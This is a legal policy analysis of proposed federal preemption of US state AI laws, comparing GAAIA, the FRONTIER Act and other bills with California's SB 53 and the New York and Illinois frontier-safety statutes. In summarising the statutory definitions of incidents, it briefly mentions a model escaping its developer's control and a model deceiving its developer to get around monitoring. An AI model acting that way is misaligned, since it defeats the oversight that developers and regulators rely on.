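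The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 came closer to a general principle. It recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development is an interstate matter with consequences for national security. States would have kept their police powers to enforce generally applicable laws against AI companies, as well as control over zoning and their own use of AI. The police powers exception was much narrower than a safety exception. It would have let a state sue an AI company under its ordinary fraud law, but it would not have covered a safety rule written for AI, because such a rule is not a generally applicable law.

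### The wording of the Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), which would put the idea of drawing the line at development into law. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes its central clause, which would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

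The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it. This includes choosing training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it (further training that adapts a model to a purpose), and evaluating whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for deployment. Deploying a model means making it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

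GAAIA would almost certainly preempt a state rule that forbids the release of a frontier model until its developer has tested it for dangerous capabilities, because the definition's reference to safety thresholds explicitly covers such testing. The draft has no safety exception, so proving that the tests save lives would not help the state.

GAAIA would leave in place state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the offering and use of products built on it. It would also leave in place generally applicable laws and common-law remedies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists civil rights, workplace and privacy laws as examples of general laws, and product liability claims as an example of common-law remedies.

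In exchange, states would get federal rules for developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks and hire auditors to check it. The auditors would need a license from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules.

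Trahan's office also listed the state laws it expected GAAIA to displace. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all aimed at catastrophic risk, would become federal standards. GAAIA would also displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in the images, audio and video their systems generate.

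### Would courts read the clause by its effects?

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that a court's list could be much longer. He considers GAAIA the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

No existing federal preemption clause uses the words "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles what they mean. Bullock considers them narrower than "related to", which the airline and trucking clauses use, but broader than "expressly regulates", which the federal law on spam email uses. The spam law preempts a state law only if the state law's text names the forbidden subject. He therefore expects courts to look at how a state law affects model development, even if its text is about something else.

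Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute bars states from adding to the federal rules for how slaughterhouses operate. Those rules allowed some pigs that could not walk to enter the food supply after inspection. California required slaughterhouses to kill such animals at once and banned the sale of their meat. The California law was about animals that could not walk, although Bullock describes the pigs as inhumanely raised. California defended the sales ban as a rule about selling meat, not about running a slaughterhouse.

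The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the distinction because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't follow it. California won the later case about pigs' living space with a similar sales ban, but the challengers in that case had no federal preemption clause to rely on. An express preemption clause can therefore defeat a condition of sale that the dormant Commerce Clause would allow.

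The obvious way around GAAIA is for a state to recast its testing rule as a ban on *offering* an untested model to the public. The state could then argue that offering happens after development. A court would very probably reject that argument and treat the ban as a command to test, just as the Supreme Court in the meat decision treated a sales ban as a command to slaughterhouses.

Bullock goes further and predicts that courts would also strike down a law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. On that basis, he thinks GAAIA would almost certainly preempt some California privacy rules on automated decisions and Colorado's SB 189, the notice-based law that replaced the state's 2024 act. He is less sure about child safety laws for chatbots. Those laws apply to the companies that offer them, but some of the requirements may be impossible to meet without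 retraining the model.

*National Meat* only partly supports his argument. California's sales ban repeated a requirement that the same law imposed directly on slaughterhouses, so its purpose was obvious. The Court also accepted that states could ban the slaughter of horses for food, because such a ban keeps horses out of slaughterhouses altogether rather than regulating how they are handled there. A state could also point to the word "specifically", which the Court used in the Illinois licensing case to protect general laws. A court could sensibly strike down a disguised training rule and still uphold a chatbot rule that some companies find easiest to meet through training.

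### The missing word "model"

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the technology policy newsletter *Out of Control*, accuses Bullock of repeatedly writing "AI development" where the clause has "the development of any artificial intelligence model". GAAIA defines a model as a set of parameter values or weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a *system* built around a model. Only a few companies train frontier models, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars per model, but everyone from multinational companies to lone hobbyists builds systems. The author estimates that people build hundreds of thousands of new systems each year, and probably millions.

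The difference is easy to overlook because many state laws use "developer" for anyone who builds AI software. Under GAAIA, much of what those laws call development would count as activity after a model's deployment. For instance, Colorado's SB 189 applies to developers of decision-making technology, most of whom do not train models.

The paper also responds to the argument about chatbots. Idaho's law requires chatbot operators to make disclosures, protect minors and respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators can do all this with filters, instructions to the model, parental controls and human review. Many could not retrain the model because another company owns it.

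On this view, the clause would apply to little beyond the frontier safety laws, the parts of AB 2013 about training data and some of California's privacy rules. The author accepts that courts would see through clever drafting, but sees nothing evasive in a state regulating products when Congress has left products to the states.

The reply is right about the text, and a court would very probably start from GAAIA's distinction between models and systems. But the clause is broader than the reply suggests. Trahan's own office counts part of SB 942 as a law on model development, although that law covers companies based on how many people use their products. Also, if a model is a set of weights, a company that fine-tunes someone else's published model has arguably created a new model, which nobody has deployed yet. A bank that adapts an open model to judge loan applications might then claim protection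 from state rules on how it adapts the model. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a frontier model, so many more companies could make this claim.

### Texas as a test case

The two sides disagree most sharply about the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). Among other things, it prohibits developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, or one intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Bullock lists it among the laws that GAAIA would almost certainly preempt. The reply argues that TRAIGA regulates systems, and that it bars the state attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system "that has not been deployed".

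Suppose a company fine-tunes a published model to produce abuse images and sells access to it online. Texas could penalize the company for distributing the system, which TRAIGA also forbids. Distribution happens after deployment, so GAAIA's exemption would protect that part of the case. If the company had trained the model but never released it, Texas could not have sought penalties under TRAIGA anyway.

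The case is harder when a company trains such a model and hands it to someone else, who builds and runs the website. Texas might want to punish the trainer for helping develop the system. The trainer could argue that it worked on the model only before deployment. TRAIGA's limit on penalties would not fully answer this defense, because it restricts when Texas may sue without changing which conduct is unlawful. But handing over the model might count as deploying it, which would bring Texas back within the exemption.

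So both sides overstate their case. Most of TRAIGA's rules on these systems would probably survive GAAIA, though that prediction is fairly firm where a company has distributed the system and much weaker where Texas objects only to the training. In every version of the example, Texas could still use its ordinary criminal laws on child sexual abuse material, because GAAIA exempts laws that apply generally.

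### Three years, and what happens if part of the bargain fails

GAAIA's preemption clause would expire three years after enactment. Trahan's office presents the limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. The official summary gives no end date for developers' duties, so if Congress did nothing, those duties would remain as a minimum and states could add stricter rules. States could presumably also enforce any laws they had left on their books.

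Bullock is more worried about the laws that states would not pass in the meantime. He sees the existing frontier laws as a starting point and expects state legislatures to pass stricter ones between 2027 and 2029 as models become more dangerous. If Congress failed to strengthen its own rules during those years, developers would face only the standards of 2026. A three-year limit reassures states less in AI than it might in trucking, because the strongest models can change completely in that time.

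A court could also undo the bargain by striking down only part of GAAIA. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that the act does not specify what would then happen to the rest. Courts normally presume that the rest stands, so a developer might defeat the audit requirement and keep the protection from state audit laws. If courts removed enough of the federal duties, GAAIA would start to resemble the bare moratorium of 2025, which would strengthen the objection from *Murphy* that Congress was simply giving orders to the states. Congress could prevent this by providing that the preemption clause falls if the duties are struck down.

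### The later bills

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their clause in July 2026, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the bill's section on state law "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, names the functions as transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. According to an automated summary by PRIA, a bill-tracking service, states would have kept general laws, rules on the use of AI, protection of minors and control over their own purchases.

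The July bill would also have given the federal government a larger role by letting the Commerce Secretary restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Unlike GAAIA, it would probably have left a state law on training-data summaries in place, because such a law has little to do with catastrophic risk. The word "new" also suggests that states might have kept their existing frontier laws.

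In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report of its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether it would override all such laws or only those on frontier models.

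Days after that report, more than a dozen advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards and independent audits. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they also urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

By December the bills had moved toward that position. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name on it, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and a group of House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would preempt stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and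 make developers liable for harmful actions their models take on their own. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Under any of these bills, a state rule requiring developers to test frontier models before release would very probably survive if it demanded at least as much as federal law. But if the Commerce Department approved a model under the MONITOR Act and a state banned it anyway, the developer could still argue, as Honda did in the airbag case, that the state was defeating a deliberate federal decision. That argument would be weak if Congress had expressly allowed stricter state laws. State laws would matter more at first because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

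### Four ways to divide the work

Congress could still write a safety exception. Its main advantage is that courts would decide whether a state rule prevents harm, as they have done with trucking rules for three decades. States could also act on dangers that Congress had not foreseen. But most state laws on frontier models are safety laws, so the exception would save much of what supporters of preemption want to remove. It would suit a statute meant to free the AI market from price and service rules better than one meant to create a federal safety regulator.

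One practical argument for drawing the line between development and use is that a developer trains a model once for the whole country, so no state can regulate that work for its own residents alone. A hospital or school, however, uses the model in one place. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes GAAIA as a single federal baseline for frontier development that largely preserves state authority over deployment and consumer products.

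Training and use are hard to regulate separately because a harm that appears during use can be caused by training. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws don't separate the two stages neatly. Some require paperwork or a risk assessment before deployment because an employer will later use the system to choose workers. A court would have to decide how much of such a law concerns the model and how much concerns the job applicant.

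Bullock prefers one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces a state duty only when it creates a federal duty of the same kind. His best argument is that a federal agency can do some of this work better than a state. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, but the developers pay the auditors, and the statute gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors. He fears that auditors would compete to cause their clients the least trouble. CAISI could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of auditors who broke those rules.

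One-to-one preemption works only if the federal duties match the state ones, and by Trahan's own list, GAAIA's do not. AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, but GAAIA would require reports only from frontier companies. It would replace SB 942's mandatory marks with voluntary standards. Even on catastrophic risk, the duties match only loosely. GAAIA would give developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A developer could fairly argue that a federal duty need not copy every state deadline, but someone would then have to decide how much difference is acceptable.

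A federal floor avoids that problem because it leaves stricter state laws in place. Its supporters can also point out that states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none. The main objection, which Representative Erin Houchin makes in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), is that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would slow American companies in their competition with China. The strictest state could in practice set the rule for everyone, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state.

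The table shows how the four designs would probably treat five hypothetical state rules. It assumes that the safety exception is part of a statute that otherwise preempts all state laws aimed at AI, and that the one-to-one statute imposes the same duties as the July FRONTIER Act.

| State rule | Safety exception | Federal floor | One-to-one | Development and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release | Stands | Stands | Uncertain | Falls |
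| Report a catastrophic-risk incident within 72 hours | Probably stands | Stands | Falls | Uncertain |
| Publish a summary of training data | Probably falls | Stands | Stands | Falls |
| Direct suicidal chatbot users to help | Probably stands | Stands | Stands | Probably stands |
| Do not use AI to set apartment rents | Falls | Stands | Stands | Stands |

A safety exception and a development line give nearly opposite results for the testing rule and the rent rule, although politicians defend each approach as a compromise. It is unclear whether one-to-one preemption would block the testing rule, because transparency, auditing and reporting do not obviously include a duty to test. A developer would argue that testing is part of an audit, and the state would answer that Congress had not legislated on testing.

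For catastrophic risk, one-to-one preemption has the best case if Congress makes the federal duties at least as strong as the state ones and lets preemption last only as long as those duties do. Developers would then have a single set of rules on the subjects Congress has addressed, and states would remain free to act on the rest. If Congress adopts only weak duties, a federal floor is safer because states could still correct Congress's mistake.

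### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027 (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Any bill that has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

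Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated the morning after the election that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. He expected a stronger bill than the July FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, to pass in the first few months of 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also think a federal standard is possible, but they do not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

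President Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, far more than Democrats will have. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat might persuade Trump to sign a strong AI law. If it doesn't, Democrats may have to offer him some preemption for his signature, and the wording of GAAIA and the July FRONTIER Act would be the obvious starting point.

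## Catastrophic-risk laws for frontier models

If Democrats traded away some state authority, three statutes would probably be preempted first. California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act phases in over 2027 and 2028. All three aim to prevent mass deaths and very large damage, which would help them qualify for a safety exception but leave them open to preemption if Congress put a federal agency in charge of AI safety.

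### What the three states require

The three laws use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

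The definition of catastrophic risk appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California act. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
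- with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it controls the risks of using its models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

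Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone, or one that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Developers may not punish employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

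Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a statement about their owners and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

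Illinois adopted a similar filing rule and became the first state to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor to check each year whether a large developer has complied with the framework and transparency rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings.

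| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing and fee required to operate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

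### California's reasons for acting

Suppose Congress preempted all state laws aimed at AI but preserved the states' safety authority over AI models, as it did with their safety authority over motor vehicles in trucking. Under the test the Tenth Circuit applied to Vail's delivery rules, California would have to show that a genuine concern for safety motivated SB 53 and that the act has a logical connection to safety.

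The evidence of motive is strong. In its findings, the legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers that concerned it. Legislators also had specific examples before the bill became law. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to seek toxic molecules, and the system generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. Vail won with less evidence than this, relying on its officials' testimony and one incident in which a pedestrian was sideswiped.

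New York's findings would be less persuasive on their own because its legislature reused much of California's text, including the claim that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". Courts give little weight to a brief statement of purpose, and they might give even less to one copied from another state. New York's lawyers would want evidence from the state's own hearings.

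Developers could argue that California also had economic aims, but this should not matter much, because Vail had other goals too. The findings mention competition and public trust, and the act sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that it would create "a level playing field" because companies would otherwise be tempted to cut back on safety to compete. The competition that worried Anthropic was dangerous because it could make models less safe.

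The revenue threshold is easier to challenge. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that the bill should focus on the risk of a model, not the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as a small developer with a powerful model. A group of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. If a model is equally dangerous whoever builds it, a developer could argue that California was really trying to regulate big technology companies.

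In SB 53's findings, the California legislature explained that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That reason is economic, but it explains why the state exempted some companies, not why it regulated the others. Vail could restrict the busiest carriers and leave others alone. Exemptions look worse when they favor local businesses, as Iowa's truck exemptions did, but SB 53 puts much of its burden on California's own industry. New York is slightly more open to this objection because it exempts academic research at colleges and universities "in New York state", although few universities could afford to train a model this large.

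### Does publishing a safety plan prevent harm?

SB 53 is more vulnerable on its connection to safety. The act doesn't require any model to be safe, and the committee acknowledged in its analysis that the act prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which meets the act's requirements with a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers could also quote the legislature, which wrote that it intended "to create more transparency" but that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

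The state could reply that SB 53 requires more than disclosure. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that has promised to withhold any model that can help design a pathogen can't quietly drop the promise, because it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Newsom's expert group argued more broadly for disclosing risk assessments, citing the tobacco industry as a parallel. The industry hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and publishing it would have let the public and regulators respond sooner.

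California probably could not avoid the safety question by arguing that it only makes developers keep their promises. American Airlines' customers could sue the airline for breaking its promises because it had written its terms voluntarily. But California requires developers to make their promises, and its attorney general enforces them.

The framework requirement would probably still pass. Courts ask for a logical connection, not proof that a rule works, and they usually defer to the state unless they see signs of pretext. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are more closely connected to safety because they alert someone who can act on a danger. Illinois's audits would strengthen the state's case because an outsider would check whether each developer follows its plan. The weakest provision is the duty to publish basic facts about a model, such as the languages it supports, because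 those facts have little to do with preventing mass deaths.

SB 53 also covers some harm that may not count as a safety problem. The act's definition of "property" includes intangible property, so a model that stole $1 billion in digital assets without hurting anyone would have caused a catastrophe under the act. Developers could argue that preventing theft isn't safety, since Puerto Rico failed to defend its package rules as crime prevention. But Puerto Rico lost because its rules had nothing to do with the safety of trucks, while California's rules concern how the model itself behaves. A court would probably not reject the framework duty just because one of the dangers it addresses is financial.

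### SB 53 clause by clause

The table lists the predicted effect of three federal statutes on each main part of SB 53. The first preempts all state laws aimed at AI but has a trucking-style safety exception for AI models. The second gives one federal agency exclusive authority over frontier safety, and the third is GAAIA.

| Provision of SB 53 | Safety exception | Exclusive federal authority | GAAIA |
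|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Probably stands | Falls | Falls |
| Summarize risk assessments when releasing a model | Probably stands | Falls | Probably falls |
| Publish a model's languages and intended uses | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably stands |
| Report incidents involving released models | Stands | Falls | Probably stands |
| Report incidents involving unreleased models | Stands | Falls | Probably falls |
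| Report risks from the internal use of unreleased models | Probably stands | Falls | Probably falls |
| Protect whistleblowers | Stands | Uncertain | Probably stands |
| Plan a public computing cluster | Stands | Stands | Stands |

If the federal government had exclusive authority, SB 53's findings about biological attacks would count against California. Calling SB 53 a transparency law would probably not prevent preemption, just as Illinois's hazardous-waste licensing laws were preempted even though they had a second purpose.

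Whistleblower protection is harder to classify. The nuclear laboratory technician who won in the Supreme Court in 1990 said her employer had punished her for reporting safety violations, but she sued under a general state rule about emotional distress. California wrote SB 53's whistleblower section specifically for catastrophic AI risks, so a court could distinguish her case. The state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, would almost certainly survive preemption.

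GAAIA would divide SB 53 differently. It would preempt state laws that specifically regulate a model's development, meaning what the developer does before making the model available to a third party. A safety framework consists mostly of decisions made during development, so GAAIA would very likely preempt SB 53's framework requirement. A model used only inside the company also remains in development, however much the company relies on it. California would therefore probably lose its reports on the risks of unreleased models, which outsiders are least able to notice themselves.

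GAAIA preserves state laws on activities after deployment, so if a publicly available model escaped control and injured someone in California, the state could probably still require a report. Whistleblower rules would probably survive too, because they govern how a company treats its employees, not how it trains a model. These predictions are less firm, since Trahan's office expected GAAIA to turn SB 53 as a whole into a federal standard. A court might also treat the incident-reporting requirement as part of a single program for regulating model development.

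### What would remain after a partial defeat

If federal law preempted only some of these provisions, a court would have to decide whether the others could remain in force. California's legislature included a severability clause for this situation. If a court finds a provision "or its application" invalid, the rest stays in force as long as it can take effect without the invalid part.

Under GAAIA, the risk summaries would probably disappear along with the framework, because they describe assessments that developers carry out under the framework. The penalty for breaking a framework would no longer apply to anything. Whistleblowers could still report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but they could no longer report violations of the preempted duties as violations of state law. Incident reports for released models could continue because they don't depend on the framework.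 California would still learn about many disasters after they happened, but it would lose its main rule requiring developers to plan ahead.

The words "or its application" in SB 53's severability clause could help California. The law's reporting duty doesn't distinguish between released and unreleased models, so a court could leave the text intact and bar the state from enforcing it for unreleased ones. New York's severability clause refers to invalid clauses, sentences and sections but not to invalid applications. A developer could therefore argue that New York's entire reporting duty must be struck down, although a court could still limit its order to unreleased models.

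New York's filing rule would be easier to divide. It prohibits a company without a current filing from *developing*, *deploying* or *operating* a frontier model. A court applying GAAIA could block enforcement against companies that only develop a model in New York and leave the rule in place for those that offer one there.

### What GAAIA would add and remove

In some respects GAAIA's rules would be stronger than the state laws they replaced. Illinois requires an annual audit of compliance, but GAAIA would require one every six months and would require auditors to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. Under the draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), they are good enough only if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The federal AI center, CAISI, could order an extra audit after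 a serious incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks, which Bullock thinks would make it harder for a company to comply with a vague one.

GAAIA would cover some incidents earlier too. If hackers stole a frontier model from its developer, the three states would require a report only once the theft led to death, injury, or a catastrophe. GAAIA would treat the theft itself as a critical safety incident, as it would any failure of a model's safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt.

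The federal list has no separate entry for a model that deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, although some cases would count as a loss of control or a failure of safeguards. GAAIA would also exempt any company with revenue of $50 million or less. State reporting duties have no such minimum, so they cover a start-up that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but has little revenue. New York and Illinois would also lose some or all of their ownership filings, which GAAIA doesn't replace.

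GAAIA's weakest part is its whistleblower protection, which would cover employees who report violations of federal law but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Bullock considers this a serious defect because legal work on frontier models could endanger the public. California and Illinois protect both kinds of report. Their whistleblower rules would probably survive GAAIA, but employees in most other states would not gain the same protection.

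Bullock also found no clear duty for developers to fix problems that auditors identify. Trahan's office has signaled it may be willing to correct both defects. If it did, GAAIA's rules would be clearly stronger than SB 53's on most points. Otherwise, GAAIA would give the public more audits but no assurance that developers would act on them.

Congress could avoid duplicate paperwork without preempting these laws. All three states let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has approved as at least roughly equivalent. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law as compliance with its whole act if that law also required equally strict audits. A federal floor could therefore give companies much of the simplicity they want while keeping state rules available if federal enforcement failed.

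### Stronger measures and control of market entry

The current state laws let a developer release any model once it has completed the required paperwork. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would also have required developers to assess each model before releasing it and to have a way to shut down a dangerous model completely.

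The more a state decides which companies may sell a model, the more its law resembles the old federal airline controls, under which airlines needed permission to fly new routes. A duty to test a model before release resembles those controls least, because it applies the same condition to every developer and lets each one decide whether to release its model. Such a duty would very probably survive under a trucking-style exception for AI models if the tests were for catastrophic dangers.

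A power to block a model directly controls market entry. Whether it would also count as a safety rule depends on the standard officials apply. A state that blocked models only when tests showed an unreasonable risk of mass death would have a good argument that it was regulating safety, just as it is when it orders a truck with failed brakes off the road. A state that used GAAIA's test, weighing a model's benefits against its risks, would have a weaker argument because it would be judging whether the product was valuable enough to sell, which is the kind of decision that deregulation leaves to customers.

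**Mandatory insurance** is harder to predict. An insurer may demand better safety practices or charge more for a dangerous model, and victims are more likely to receive compensation. But insurance can also keep out companies that cannot afford the premium or find an insurer, even if their models are safe. The trucking statute lists insurance separately from safety, so relying on the word "safety" alone would be risky for a state. The state would have a better chance under GAAIA if it required insurance only from companies that offer a model to the public.

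A **limit on development**, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, would keep products from existing. GAAIA would certainly preempt it, and so would a statute giving a federal agency exclusive authority over frontier safety. The result under a trucking-style exception is uncertain. The state might sincerely fear a catastrophe, but size is only a rough measure of danger, so a court would probably want evidence that models above the limit are much more dangerous than those below it.

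The existing filing rules in New York and Illinois also resemble entry controls more than the rest of those laws do. They forbid a company to operate without a current filing and a paid fee, and much of the required information concerns its owners and offices. The states could defend the fee as funding for safety enforcement, and they might justify collecting contact details because regulators need to know whom to call in an emergency. It is much harder to justify on those grounds a list of everyone who has owned 5 percent of a private company in the past five years. The rule is mild in practice, since the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

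### A danger that crosses state lines

States usually justify safety laws by pointing to a local danger, such as delivery trucks on Vail's streets, but an engineered disease or a cyberattack on the banking system would not stay in one state. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional position to handle such complex national security projects. He also doubts that a New York financial regulator could supervise software companies in California as closely as the Commerce Department could.

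State officials reply that they acted because Congress had not. Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's act, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported. Anthropic told California's legislators that it preferred federal rules but that development of powerful AI would continue without a consensus in Washington.

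In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock sees this as a reason for Congress to legislate, since officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes. The episode shows that the executive branch can act against a particular model, but it doesn't suggest that Congress wanted to displace state reporting rules.

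The objection is a weak legal argument against the existing state laws, because a state may protect its residents from a danger that also threatens people elsewhere. States have long used quarantines against diseases that spread across borders. But state officials can damage their case by emphasizing their influence outside the state. Newsom's signing statement praised California's role in shaping AI policies "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer could quote that in a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, where courts consider a law's local benefits.

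The objection becomes stronger as state measures become stricter. If California requires a company to report an incident, people in Ohio lose nothing and may benefit from the warning. But if California stopped a company from training a model, people in Ohio could have to go without it too, though they had no vote in the decision. That is a good reason for Congress to take charge of any power to block models or limit their development, but a much weaker reason to preempt state reporting and whistleblower rules.

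## Transparency and disclosure mandates

California requires reports under SB 53 to help prevent disasters, but a state can require similar reports for other reasons. Suppose a company must publish a list of the datasets it used to train a model. A hospital could check the list for medical data before buying the model, an illustrator could look for a collection that contains her drawings, and a child-protection group could look for one known to contain images of abuse. Because the same duty can inform buyers, protect copyright holders or help prevent injury, a court classifying it would need evidence of the state's purpose beyond the wording of the duty.

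### What harm do California's two laws address?

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), it covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public, including systems released as far back as 2022. The summary must address twelve points, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The act sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the attorney general to enforce it through the state's general law on unfair competition.

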